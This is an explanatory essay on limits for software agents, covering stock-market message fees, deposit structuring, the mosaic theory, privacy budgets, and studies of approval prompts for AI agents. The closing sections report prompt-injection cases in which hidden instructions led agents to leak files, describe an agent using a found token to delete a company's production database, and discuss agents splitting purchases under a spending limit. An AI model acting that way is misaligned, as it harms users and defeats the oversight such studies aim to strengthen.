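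JPMorgan has since signed contracts with aggregators that account for more than 95% of these requests. The terms are secret, but the fees reportedly rise with the volume of data and depend on how the data is used (EMARKETER's *How JPMorgan’s ‘open banking’ fees are playing out*). The bank's representative told Payments Dive that companies began to ask whether they needed to request data so often once they had to pay. The claim is plausible, but it comes from the company collecting the fees. Stock markets provide better evidence of how software responds to a charge for each message.

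### How an order-to-trade ratio works

On a stock exchange, a trader can post a limit order, which is an offer to buy or sell at a stated price. The order waits in the exchange's order book until another trader accepts it or the first trader cancels it. Software can post, change and cancel orders within microseconds, and most of these orders never lead to a trade. US markets handled about 5 million trades and quotes a day in 2000, and sometimes that many in a second by late 2012, according to figures quoted in *Do retail traders suffer from high frequency traders?* (Malinova, Park and Riordan, 2013).

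An order-to-trade ratio compares the orders a trader sends with the trades that result. A high ratio may mean that a trader is filling the exchange's systems with offers it doesn't expect anyone to accept. EU Delegated Regulation 2017/566, as adopted in 2016, requires exchanges to calculate the ratio like this:

ratio = (orders ÷ trades) − 1

An exchange must calculate the ratio of orders to trades both by number and by volume, and each exchange sets its own maximum. Both calculations are necessary because a trader could lower the ratio by number by making tiny trades. If a firm posts 500 orders for 200 shares each, then makes 50 trades of ten shares each, its ratio is 500 ÷ 50 − 1 = 9 by number and 100,000 ÷ 500 − 1 = 199 by volume.

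The regulation treats messages that submit, change or cancel an order as orders, with a few exceptions. An annex specifies how to count each type. Exchanges typically count a new limit order as one, a cancellation as one and a change as two. A quote that offers both to buy and to sell counts double.

Counting a change as two solves a problem that affects many other counts of software actions. A program can move its price by sending one "change" message, or by cancelling the order and posting a new one. If a change counted as one, the first method would add half as much to the count as the second for the same result. With these weights, a trader who posts an order and moves its price ten times before trading is counted as sending 21 orders either way, and has a ratio of 20.

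### Canada charged for every message

Canada's investment industry regulator, IIROC, monitors trading on the country's stock markets and recovers its costs from the industry. It charged by trading volume until 1 April 2012, when it also began charging for messages, which it defined as trades and as orders submitted, changed or cancelled. That month the fee was about 0.022 cents per message and 5.5 cents per trade, so a trade cost about as much as 250 messages.

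After this tiny fee took effect, the number of messages fell by about 30% between March and April, according to Malinova and colleagues. *High Frequency Market Making to Large Institutional Trades* (2019) looked only at high-frequency traders, who use the fastest software, and found a drop of about 20% in their daily messages.

Trading also became more expensive for some traders. The spread, the gap between the best price for buying a share and the best price for selling it, grew by 9%, probably because market makers were protecting themselves against losses from outdated prices. A market maker offers to buy a share at $10.00 and sell it at $10.02, and earns the two cents when it does both. If good news raises the share's value to $10.10, a fast trader can buy it from the market maker for $10.02. The market maker can avoid that loss by updating its prices constantly, which takes many messages.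 If each message costs money, it may update less often and protect itself with a wider gap, such as $9.99 and $10.03.

Large institutions paid more to buy or sell immediately at the best available price, while for ordinary investors that cost did not change significantly. But ordinary investors also often use limit orders, and their returns from those fell. The institutions' returns from immediate orders almost doubled despite the wider spreads. The fee therefore hurt some investors and helped others, and it did not simply protect small investors from fast machines.

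The study has some weaknesses as a test of the fee. The fee applied to all Canadian markets from the same day, so there were no Canadian shares without it to compare with. Traders also had to guess what they would pay, because IIROC divided its costs according to each firm's share of the month's messages and announced no price in advance. Caution about an unknown bill may have caused some of the 30% drop, and a published price of 0.022 cents might have had less effect. However, Malinova and colleagues cite a later study of a smaller Canadian market, Chi-X, which covered 19 months and also found wider spreads.

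### Italy and Norway charged for the excess

Borsa Italiana, the Milan exchange, introduced its charge one day after the Canadian regulator did. According to The Trade, firms trading on the main share market could send 100 orders for each trade without paying. Beyond that, they paid one cent per order, or two cents if they exceeded the ratio at least fivefold. A firm that made 50 trades could send 5,000 orders free. If it sent 8,000, it would owe one cent for each of the other 3,000, or €30.

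Friederich and Payne (2015), in *Order-to-trade ratios and market liquidity*, compared Italian shares with a sample of shares from across Europe. After the charge was introduced, depth, the number of shares on offer at the quoted prices, collapsed for the most heavily traded Italian shares. When depth is low, a large purchase uses up the cheapest offers and pushes the price up. Trades moved prices more than before, though spreads stayed the same. The European sample showed no such changes.

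Unlike a simple before-and-after study, this design uses a comparison group to rule out shocks that affected all of Europe. It can't rule out shocks specific to Italy, where investors were worried about government debt at the time. *Curbing the growth of stock trading?* (Capelle-Blancard, 2015) examines liquidity and volatility on the Italian exchange from 2011 to 2013, and finds that neither the same charge nor a later tax on share trading had a meaningful impact. Since the two studies disagree, the result probably depends on the choice of measures, comparison or period, so the Italian evidence of harm is weaker than Friederich and Payne's study alone suggests.

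The Oslo exchange introduced a fee on excessive order-to-trade ratios later in 2012. In *Throttling hyperactive robots*, Jørgensen, Skjeltorp and Ødegaard found that traders' ratios fell, but depth, spreads and volatility were largely unaffected. They think the results differed from those in Italy and Canada because Oslo designed its fee to encourage traders to keep offering shares. The fee reportedly excluded orders that had stayed in the book for more than a second, which other traders had a real chance to accept.

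| Market | What the trader paid for | Effect on messages | Effect on the market |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | Every message | Down about 30% | Spreads up 9% |
| Italy | Orders above 100 per trade | Not the focus of either study | Less depth (Friederich and Payne), or no meaningful impact (Capelle-Blancard) |
| Norway | Excess orders, in a scheme meant to spare useful ones | Ratios fell | Little change |

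The design explanation makes sense. A market maker that follows the news closely sends many messages for each trade, so a charge on every message falls most heavily on the traders who keep prices up to date. A fee that spares useful orders should do less damage, but three markets are too few to prove this. They also differed in size, fee level and the firms that traded there. The fee in Oslo may have had little effect because few traders exceeded the limit. No exchange tried two designs on similar shares at the same time, which would have been a much better test.

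### What this suggests about other software

The Canadian result is good evidence that a very small price can change what software does, at least when its owners watch their costs closely, as high-frequency traders do. They make a tiny profit on each trade and adjust their programs constantly. But at the Canadian rate, the firm that asked its agent to write to 400 suppliers would pay less than ten cents for all 430 of its requests, and nobody there would redesign the agent to save that.

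Making fewer requests is also not always better. A market maker that sends fewer messages leaves outdated prices in the book, and an agent that makes fewer requests may rely on outdated information. If the firm's agent skipped the ten requests that read the contact list and used a copy from last year, it would make 2% fewer requests but send some of the messages to people who had left. A company that wants its agent to make fewer requests could follow Oslo's example and exempt requests that prevent mistakes, such as those that check an address before sending a message.

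None of the stock market studies tested a fixed cap like the EU's four-times rule. A trader facing a fee can still send an extra message if it is worth more than the fee, but an app that has used up its four requests can't make a fifth, even if it detects signs that someone is emptying the account. A fixed cap may therefore do some damage that is worse than anything the trading studies measured. However, a cap still works when owners ignore their bills.

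A ratio might suit some other software better than a fee or a cap, because it allows more requests to a program that does more useful work. JPMorgan's figures imply almost eight requests for every one that a customer initiated, and a bank could set a maximum for that ratio, as exchanges do. But trades make an unusually good denominator because each needs another party who is willing to pay, whereas an app could improve its ratio with the bank by nagging its users to press "refresh". A ratio would also be unfair to software that can do its job well without finding anything. A fraud monitor may read an account thousands of times a year and find no fraud, and its ratio would be worst for the customers whose accounts were safe.

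## Can permitted steps add up to a forbidden result?

A rule that checks each act separately can allow an agent to do in steps what it would not allow in one act. Suppose a firm lets its software agent spend up to $500 at a time without approval, and the agent needs to buy 20 office chairs at $300 each. One order for all 20 would cost $6,000 and need approval, but the agent could order the chairs one at a time without approval. It might do this without trying to avoid the limit, for example if the shop's website accepts only one chair per order.

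The firm could use aggregation, judging several acts together by their combined size, purpose or effect, as the High Court did when it considered Lennon's emails as a whole. It would have to decide which purchases to add up and over what period, and somebody would have to keep the total. Banks, courts and database designers have all faced these choices. The database designers have the best answer, though it works only for some kinds of harm.

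### Cash deposits and the ban on splitting them

American banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000 to the government. The reports help agencies detect money laundering, tax evasion and drug trafficking, according to *31 U.S. Code § 5324*, a guide by the law firm Federal Criminal Defense Advocates. If banks looked at each deposit alone, someone with $18,000 could avoid a report by depositing $9,000 in the morning and $9,000 in the afternoon. Banks therefore add up each customer's cash deposits for the business day, and add up cash withdrawals separately. The totals include transactions that the bank knows other people made for the customer.

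This still leaves two gaps, because the total resets each day and each bank keeps its own. The customer could deposit half the money on Tuesday or at another bank. The U.S. Code's *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited* deals with both gaps by making it a crime to split transactions "for the purpose of evading" the reporting requirements. Lawyers call this structuring. It is a crime even if the money comes from a lawful source, as Combs (2026) points out in *§ 5324*. The maximum sentence is five years in prison, or ten if the structuring is part of a pattern of illegal activity involving more than $100,000 in 12 months, according to FindLaw's *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited*.

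The ban depends on intention because the deposits themselves can look innocent. A restaurant that takes $9,000 in cash every day and deposits it each evening commits no offence. Someone who has $18,000 in cash and deposits half on each of two days to avoid a report commits an offence, even though the bank's records for those two days could be identical to the restaurant's.

*Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994) shows what evidence of intention can look like. Waldemar Ratzlaf owed a Reno casino $160,000 and arrived with $100,000 in cash. The casino told him it would have to report a payment that large, then lent him a limousine and an employee to take him to local banks. He bought a cashier's cheque for less than $10,000 at each one. The Supreme Court overturned his conviction because the law then punished only "willful" violations, and prosecutors hadn't proved he knew that splitting the money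 was illegal. Congress removed that requirement a few months later, so prosecutors now have to prove only that a person meant to avoid the report.

### Why intention is hard to find in software

An agent may split work for reasons unrelated to avoiding a limit. A service may return only 100 records at a time or fail on large requests, and a script may send a job in pieces because that is faster. The log of 20 orders for chairs looks the same whether the shop sells them one at a time or the agent worked out that a larger order would need approval. Ratzlaf's conversation with the casino was good evidence of intent because most people who visit several banks haven't recently been told about the reporting rule. But an agent usually has its spending limit in its instructions, so its knowledge of the limit is very weak evidence that it split an order to avoid approval.

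It is also unclear whose purpose would matter. If a court treated the agent as a tool, as the Ninth Circuit treated Perplexity's Assistant, it would look for the firm's purpose and might find only that someone at the firm wanted chairs.

Investigators have an advantage with software because they can repeat the task. Suppose the firm raises the limit to $1,000 and runs the agent again. If the agent now orders three chairs at a time, for $900, the limit was probably shaping its orders. If it still orders one at a time, the shop's website is the more likely explanation. The firm would need to run the test several times, since agents don't always act the same way. Even then, the test would show only that the limit caused the splitting. The agent may have understood "up to $500 at a time" as an instruction to keep its orders small, which is closer to obedience than to evasion. With a limit on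 the total cost of the chairs, the firm wouldn't need to know why the agent split its orders, because 20 orders of $300 would still count as $6,000.

### When does watching someone become a search?

Information is harder to add up than money. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches, and police generally need a warrant for a search. *The Mosaic Theory of the Fourth Amendment* (Kerr, 2012) describes how courts traditionally decided whether police had carried out a search. Under this "sequential approach", a court looks at each step by itself and finds a search only if at least one step is a search. For example, if an officer puts a key into the lock of a house and then opens the door, the court first considers inserting the key, then opening the door.

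A drug case in Washington, D.C. challenged this approach. Investigators attached a GPS device to a car driven by Antoine Jones, a nightclub owner. The device recorded where the car went for 28 days and produced more than 2,000 pages of data. Under an earlier case, *United States v. Knotts*, following a car on public roads did not count as a search, because anyone could see it there. Anyone could also have seen each of Jones's trips.

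In *United States v. Maynard* (2010), an appeals court held that the 28 days together were a search. Judge Douglas Ginsburg reasoned that a stranger might see any one journey but would not see them all. Journeys seen together also reveal things that no single journey does. An observer can infer little from a woman's visit to a gynaecologist, but more if she visits a baby shop a few weeks later. Kerr named this approach the mosaic theory. Judge David Sentelle disagreed, in a passage quoted by the legal website Lawfare: "The sum of an infinite number of zero-value parts is also zero." But information doesn't add up the way money does. A thief can do almost nothing with one digit of a four-digit PIN but can open the account with all four.

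The Supreme Court reviewed the case as *United States v. Jones* (2012) and decided it on the narrower ground that attaching the device was a trespass. However, five justices wrote or joined separate opinions that supported some form of the mosaic theory. Justice Samuel Alito thought police had "surely" crossed the line by the fourth week, and saw no need to say exactly where it was. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Court held that obtaining seven days of a phone's location records was a search. It did not decide whether obtaining records for a shorter period would also be a search.

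### Which acts belong in the same mosaic?

Kerr's main objection is that courts would have to decide which acts to group together, and nothing in the Constitution helps them do so. Suppose the Supreme Court said that seven days of tracking is a search and anything less is not. In each of these cases, adapted from Kerr's examples, one reasonable way of counting goes over the limit and another stays under it:

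| What the police do | One total | Another total |
|---|---|---|
| Switch on a GPS device for one hour a day for 28 days | 28 days | 28 hours |
| Track a car for five days, then for three days a few years later | 8 days | 5 days, then 3 days |
| State police track a car for five days, then federal agents do the same | 10 days | 5 days each |
| Use GPS for six days, phone records for three and an officer for one | 10 days | 6 days of GPS |

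Kerr also asks what happens to evidence gathered before the limit is reached. If police track someone for ten days and see a crime on the second, when the tracking was still legal, it isn't clear whether passing the limit on the eighth day makes that evidence unlawful. Software could handle this better than courts do, because it could block the act that would exceed the limit instead of ruling the earlier ones unlawful afterwards.

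Supporters of the mosaic theory reply that judges apply vague standards all the time and can work out the answers case by case. Kerr finds it telling that most of the experts who say this don't offer answers themselves. The legal scholar Christopher Slobogin did, drafting a statute with fixed periods such as 20 minutes and 48 hours. A statute meets the objection about duration fairly well, because legislators can pick a number without claiming to have discovered it, as they do with speed limits. It doesn't settle whether state and federal tracking should count toward one total.

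Another reply is to measure when a mosaic forms. The computer scientist Steven Bellovin reports in *Machine Learning and the Fourth Amendment* (2014) that he and his colleagues used machine learning to test whether the theory has a scientific basis and at what point police have collected enough data to form a mosaic. Measuring this would be better than relying on a judge's intuition, but the answer would presumably change whenever the software got better at drawing inferences. Police could then need a warrant to collect an amount of data that they had lawfully collected without one the year before.

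Lower courts divided over the theory after *Carpenter* (Tokson, *The "Mosaic Theory" and the Aftermath of Carpenter*, 2020). Federal appeals courts repeatedly declined to apply it to cameras mounted on poles, as one of them acknowledged in a ruling excerpted in *D.C.Cir.: Pole camera not governed by mosaic theory*. In January 2026, a federal judge dismissed a challenge to 176 cameras that read number plates in Norfolk, Virginia. The judge grouped the cameras into 75 clusters and found that they weren't extensive enough to track people's movements comprehensively, according to the campaign website Ban the Cams (*Judge dismisses case alleging use of Flock cameras in Virginia city*, 2026). The plaintiffs planned to appeal. On this reasoning, a city that keeps adding cameras could eventually need a warrant to use them, but it couldn't tell in advance which camera would trigger that requirement.

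### Two hours of location data

In *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), the Supreme Court removed the need to count for one kind of surveillance. In 2019 a man robbed a credit union in Virginia. The police had no suspect, so they obtained a warrant requiring Google to list the phones within 150 metres of the credit union during the hour around the robbery. Google's Location History service recorded a phone's position about every two minutes, or 720 times a day. The first list covered 19 people. The police then obtained two hours of movements for nine of them, including movements outside the circle, and finally got three names, including Okello Chatrie's.

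On 29 June 2026, the Court rejected the government's argument that two hours was too short to be a search. Five justices joined the opinion, and a sixth agreed with the result. Justice Elena Kagan wrote that even one trip, such as a visit to a psychiatrist or a criminal defence lawyer, can be private. She also argued that a search must be lawful or unlawful when it starts, whatever it turns up. In a footnote, she raised puzzles much like Kerr's. If the limit were six hours, could an officer ask for the data from 6 a.m. to noon, then for another six hours from 12:30? Would a state and a federal investigation get six hours each?

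The ruling removed the seven-day limit that *Carpenter* had left in place, as Just Security's *Fencing with Fourth Amendment* explains. Kerr had argued in 2012 that courts should treat a technique as either always a search or never one, and the Court chose "always" for these records. Kerr seems to have wanted a different result, since his *Brief of Professor Orin S. Kerr as Amicus Curiae* (2026) supported the government.

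Alito dissented. He still thought the length of tracking mattered, and argued that two hours was clearly permitted even if nobody could say exactly where the line was. He was right that some cases are clear even when the line is vague. But police need to know beforehand whether to get a warrant, and a vague line is little help to an officer who wants two days of data.

Kagan's best argument against a time limit was that the police could choose their two hours from a complete record of someone's movements. A short time limit constrains an officer who has to follow a car and hope for something interesting, but it does much less to constrain one who can look back and pick the hours that matter. A cap on the number of messages an agent may open would be just as weak if the agent could search ten years of email and open only the five messages that mention a divorce.

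The Court decided only whether the police carried out a search. It left the appeals court to decide whether the warrant was valid and, according to Just Security, didn't decide whether the government can buy similar information from data brokers. Treating every request as a search avoids the grouping problem, but officers must then justify even a request for a few minutes of data.

### How a privacy budget works

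Database designers have found a way to add up small losses of privacy. Suppose a hospital lets researchers ask for totals from its patient records, but never for one person's record. A researcher asks how many patients have HIV and learns that 2,000 do, then asks how many patients other than Maria have HIV and learns that 1,999 do. A rule that checked each question alone would allow both, because both ask for a total, but the two answers together reveal Maria's diagnosis.

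Differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith introduced in 2006, prevents this by adding a random error to each answer. The hospital might answer 2,083 to the first question and 1,941 to the second, and the difference would reveal almost nothing about Maria. The errors must be large enough that adding or removing one person's record changes the probability of any answer by a factor of at most e^ε, where e is about 2.718 and ε (epsilon) is called the privacy loss. If ε is 0.01, the factor is about 1.01, so any answer is at most about 1% more likely with Maria's record than without it.

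Losses accumulate when researchers ask more questions. If the hospital draws a fresh random error for each answer, the probability of getting two particular answers is the product of their separate probabilities. One person's record can therefore change it by a factor of at most e^ε × e^ε, which is e^(2ε). The exponents add, and the same reasoning gives a simple rule for k questions:

total privacy loss ≤ k × ε

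With 400 questions at a loss of 0.01 each, the total loss is at most 4. Since e^4 is about 55, a set of answers could be up to 55 times as likely with Maria's record as without it, which is much weaker protection than the 1% limit for a single answer. A researcher could exploit this by repeating a question. At a loss of 0.01, the hospital's count would typically be wrong by about 100. But if the researcher asked the same question 400 times and averaged the answers, the errors would mostly cancel, leaving a typical error of about six.

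The simple rule assumes the worst case, in which every answer gives away as much as it can in the same direction. In practice, some answers make it look more likely that Maria's record is there and others make it look less likely. Dwork, Guy Rothblum and Salil Vadhan used this in 2010 to prove a tighter limit for large numbers of questions:

total privacy loss ≤ ε√(2k ln(1/δ)) + kε(e^ε − 1)

Here δ (delta) is a small allowed chance that the loss exceeds the limit. If δ is one in a million, the limit for the 400 questions is about 1.09 instead of 4. The main term grows with the square root of the number of questions, so four times as many questions roughly double the limit. For a few questions, the simple rule gives a lower limit. With ten, it gives 0.1 and the other formula gives about 0.17.

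The hospital can now set a privacy budget, a total loss that it won't exceed. It subtracts each answer's loss from the budget and stops answering when the budget is used up. Suppose the budget is 4, and the hospital uses the simple rule. Researchers could ask 400 questions at 0.01 each or four more precise ones at 1 each. A limit of 100 questions would work much worse, because it would stop the first group after a quarter of their questions but let others ask 100 questions at 1 each, for a total loss of 100. An agent also can't get around the budget by dividing the 400 questions among five copies, as long as all five draw on the same budget. Each copy would use 0.8, and the total would still be 4.

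### What the budget depends on

A privacy budget works only if someone can measure the harm of each act beforehand and add up the harms afterwards. The hospital can do this because it chooses the size of the random errors, and so knows the most each answer can reveal. Police had no such measure for a car journey. The hospital's measure has limits, because it treats a patient's blood type and HIV status alike.

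It also needs a single party to keep the account. If two hospitals both have Maria's records and each allows a loss of 4, the total could reach 8 without either hospital exceeding its budget. The US Census Bureau avoided this problem with the 2020 census because it alone held the answers. For the data used to draw voting districts, it set a total of 19.61, divided between information about people and information about housing. That total is so high that it guarantees little in the worst case, even if the account is accurate.

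Resetting the allowance can undo much of the protection, because people still know what earlier answers revealed. In 2017, Jun Tang and colleagues examined how Apple used differential privacy on its Mac computers. They found a privacy loss of only 1 or 2 for each piece of data, but up to 16 a day for each user across four features. The allowance was renewed every day, so under the simple rule of adding losses, the total could reach 480 in a 30-day month.

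| | Cash reports | Mosaic theory | Privacy budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who keeps the total | Each bank | Nobody at the time; a judge works it out later | Whoever holds the data |
| What is summed | Dollars of cash | Unsettled: days, readings or what they reveal | Privacy loss, ε |
| When it resets | Every business day | Unsettled | Never for the same data, if the keeper is strict |
| Protection against splitting | A ban on splitting to avoid a report | Depends on how a court groups the acts | The pieces add up to the same total |

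Cash reporting has a good unit to count, but the count is split among many parties and resets daily, so it needs a ban based on intention to cover the gaps. The mosaic theory has no agreed unit and nobody to keep the count, which is why *Chatrie*'s simpler rule is an improvement for phone records. That rule would be a poor model for most office software, since few firms want to justify every email an agent opens.

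A firm can copy the privacy budget fairly easily for money, because dollars add up and all the agent's payments can come from one account. Copying it for information is much harder. An agent can't use a supplier's address with a random error in it, so the firm can't limit what each reading reveals the way the hospital does. It also can't assign a fixed amount of the budget to facts that matter only in combination, such as a message from a hospital and three cancelled meetings. For those, the firm might use a trace policy, whose decisions depend on what the agent has already done, or block the agent's access to one of the two sources.

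## Does it work to have a person approve each action?

Many AI agents ask the user to approve some of their actions before taking them. This is the simplest kind of act-counting rule, like requiring a teenager to ask before each drive. It could catch a harmful step that a spending limit would miss, but only if people read the requests and can tell from them what the agent is about to do. In three experiments from 2026, people approved between 24% and 86% of the harmful or unrequested actions that reached them, depending on the task and the design of the prompt.

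### Ask, remember or delegate

When Anthropic launched its coding agent, Claude Code, the agent could read files freely but had to ask before it changed a file, ran a command or used the network, according to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*. Software can handle such requests in three ways:

- It can ask every time. The prompt shows the command, and the user allows or denies it.
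- It can remember the answer. A user who clicks "don't ask again" allows later actions of the same kind. Unlike consent under the GDPR, this permission applies to a tool or a type of command, not to a purpose.
- It can let an automated reviewer decide. A second model examines each proposed action and allows or blocks it.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an automated reviewer. It doesn't check file reads or edits inside the project folder, and it judges most other actions from the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It isn't given the agent's own explanations, because a persuasive one might lead it to approve an action it should block. When an action is blocked, the agent looks for a safer method. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the software asks the user.

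Anthropic had to decide what the reviewer would count as one action. Several commands joined on one line count as one, and if the agent writes a script and runs it, the reviewer judges what the script would do. If an employee had to approve every tool call in the mailing to 400 suppliers, 430 separate calls would mean 430 prompts, too many to read carefully. A script would mean one prompt, but an employee who saw only the command would have to judge 400 messages from a line of code.

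### What researchers propose and what companies sell

Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, reviewed 21 proposed systems that let users set an agent's permissions, and tried out five commercial agents in May and June 2026. They sorted the systems by how users state permissions, how the software turns those statements into internal rules, and how it enforces the rules. The table covers how users state permissions, and one proposal appears twice because it offers two methods.

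| How the user states permissions | Proposals | Commercial agents |
|---|---|---|
| No way to state them | 5 | ChatGPT agent mode |
| Plain language | 6 | None |
| Security labels, such as "private" | 3 | None |
| Choice from a fixed list | 5 | Claude, Claude Cowork, Codex, ChatGPT chat mode |
| Rules with a set structure | 2 | None |
| Any rule the user can program | 1 | None |

Only three of the proposals rely on the user to judge actions as they come up, but four of the five commercial agents did. Most of the proposals were designed with other aims. Twelve reduce the user's work, 11 express rules in a precise formal language, and 12 enforce rules without depending on a model's judgement, but none does all three. The commercial agents were better at letting users change their minds, which only six proposals clearly allow.

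The commercial agents also had faults that a user might not notice. Michael and Roesner repeatedly saw the Claude chatbot create an email draft without asking, even though it was set to "Needs approval". Claude Cowork, Anthropic's assistant for office work, offered no way to withdraw a folder permission from an old session. ChatGPT's agent mode, which controls a remote browser, had no permission settings and opened Gmail without asking. Michael and Roesner thought companies often made users choose between constant prompts and an automated reviewer they could barely see or control.

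In August 2026 Anthropic made the automated reviewer the default for new Claude Code sessions on several paid plans, and in October it announced the same change for most of its Claude apps.

### How often do people say yes?

Anthropic found that Claude Code's users approved about 93% of permission prompts and began to pay less attention within weeks of the launch. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a later figure of 97%. These rates don't prove that users were careless, because a careful reviewer would also approve 97 of 100 commands if 97 were safe. Users rejected 39% of the plans that the agent presented before starting work, so they do read some requests. But people can reject a plan because they prefer another one, so the rates for plans and commands aren't fully comparable.

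Anthropic's experiment is better evidence. A research vendor hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced one approval prompt in each session with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) blocked it, while the automated reviewer blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. That decline suggests fatigue, but most testers didn't block the command even early in a session.

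The testers had less reason to be careful than people working on their own projects, and Anthropic was evaluating a feature that it sells. In an earlier Anthropic test on 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond its instructions, the reviewer missed 17%. In most of the missed cases, it identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission.

*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) cites studies from long before AI agents in which phone users paid little attention to permission screens and people stopped noticing security warnings they saw often. After interviewing 18 software practitioners and surveying 115, the researchers warn that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue rather than a lasting preference. Software that remembers answers could therefore turn a tired user's "yes" into a permanent rule.

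Many users no longer approve each action. By June 2026, about half of command-line users of Claude Code had written a rule that let some commands run without a prompt, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks turned off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that automatic approval contributed to 80 of them. The reports don't show how often automatic approval causes damage, since people rarely report sessions in which nothing went wrong.

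According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), researchers at Google DeepMind expect some attackers to exploit reviewers' fatigue by deliberately wearing them down.

One remedy is to reduce the number of prompts. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) introduced a sandbox, which limits the folders and servers that an agent's commands can reach and lets the agent work within those limits without asking. This cut the number of prompts by 84%. A sandbox works no matter how tired the user is, but it can't prevent every harm within its limits. In a case that outside researchers reported to Anthropic, hidden instructions in a file led Claude Cowork to send a user's files to an attacker's account on Anthropic's own service, which the sandbox allowed it to contact.

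### Do users' own rules help?

If people tire of prompts, they could set rules beforehand. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this with 113 US adults who don't work in software. Each supervised an AI assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the user's tasks, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport. The other seven were overreach, meaning that they went beyond those tasks. The assistant tried to:

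- phone the airport to confirm a flight
- buy $12 travel insurance
- buy a $25 lounge pass
- permanently delete an old timesheet
- post publicly about the trip
- read the user's bank transactions
- read the user's private messages

One group of participants approved or denied every action. For a second group, a model allowed eight actions and referred ten to the participant, including all seven cases of overreach. A third group chose "allow", "ask" or "never" beforehand for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and reading private information. Five necessary actions fell outside these categories and ran automatically.

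| Permission design | Participants | Average prompts | Overreach blocked | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask every time | 34 | 18.0 | 59.6% | 142.1 seconds |
| Model reviews first | 44 | 10.0 | 53.9% | 120.0 seconds |
| User's rules apply first | 35 | 10.9 | 39.6% | 128.8 seconds, including setting the rules |

Participants completed 94.1% of the necessary actions when asked every time, 96.9% with the model's help, and also a high share with their own rules. But those rules gave the weakest protection. After statistical adjustment, the group with rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than the group that answered every prompt (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). Rules also blocked 14.5 points less than model review, but this gap is less certain because it was no longer statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. Rules took slightly less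 time than asking every time, but that difference could be due to chance.

The rules did little because participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules they set. Of the 245 attempts at overreach in that group, "never" rules blocked 31 and "allow" rules let 15 through. The other 199 triggered prompts, and participants approved 133 of them. A "never" rule for private information would have blocked two kinds of overreach without stopping any necessary action, but only ten of the 35 participants chose it. Participants couldn't have known that in advance, so choosing "ask" was reasonable.

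Fatigue doesn't explain this result well. The group with rules saw fewer prompts than the group that answered every one, but it approved 67% of the overreach that reached it, compared with 40% in the other group. Perhaps people trust an assistant more once they have given it rules, though Yan didn't test that. In the model-review group, the model referred every case of overreach to a person, and people then approved 46% of those cases.

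Some of these approvals were sensible, since many people would be glad to have an assistant phone the airport. But participants also saw 56 prompts for the kinds of action they had said before the task that the assistant should never take, and they approved 24. They may have changed their minds when they saw the details, or been less careful because no real money or messages were involved. Another weakness is that Yan added people to the rules group after random assignment had ended. Excluding them widens the gap with the group that answered every prompt to 25.0 points, but leaves only 16 people in the rules group.

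### What a single prompt hides

Even someone who reads every approval prompt may approve a harmful action, because its danger can depend on earlier steps. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor "summary totals only". Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the full invoice records into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The user has approved the recipient and the file name looks ordinary, so nothing in the prompt reveals the problem.

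Hossain and colleagues had 80 volunteers make 12 decisions each, half of them about unsafe requests. Each volunteer saw one of four kinds of prompt:

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details of the tool call | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
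| Details, the user's original instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged to show the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Arranging it better may also have helped, but the experiment was too small to confirm this. When the danger depended on several steps together, people approved seven of 30 unsafe requests whether they saw the log or the rearranged version. Half of the requests were unsafe, which is probably far more than in ordinary use, so a reviewer at work would have less reason to be suspicious.

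Better prompts also take longer to read, which makes fatigue worse if there are many of them. At these speeds, an employee would need about two hours to answer the firm's 430 prompts if each had a short description, and about four hours if each used the most helpful version. Informative prompts are therefore practical only if they are rare.

A prompt can also leave out what the action does. In 31 of the 290 reports of damaged files, people had approved commands whose effects the prompt didn't show. For example, "python3 setup.py" looks routine but runs whatever code the file contains. Anthropic thinks office workers shouldn't have to judge such commands, and designed Claude Cowork to rely more on fixed limits.

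### Which actions still deserve a prompt?

On 24 April 2026, an AI agent deleted the main database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms. According to Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, the agent was Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, and it was doing a routine job in a test environment. It tried to fix a problem with login credentials by using an access token it had found to delete a storage volume with a single API call. The volume held the company's live data and recent backups. The outage lasted 30 hours (Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*).

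The company eventually recovered the data, according to The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”*, which warns that some details come from the agent's own account. A limit on the number of calls could have prevented the deletion only if it allowed no calls at all.

A prompt before every deletion of a storage volume would have given someone a chance to stop it. An agent that asked only before irreversible actions might rarely interrupt its user. In its study of agent autonomy, Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of about a million tool calls were irreversible, or about eight in every 1,000. The estimate is rough because Claude classified the calls, often without a record of what happened afterward.

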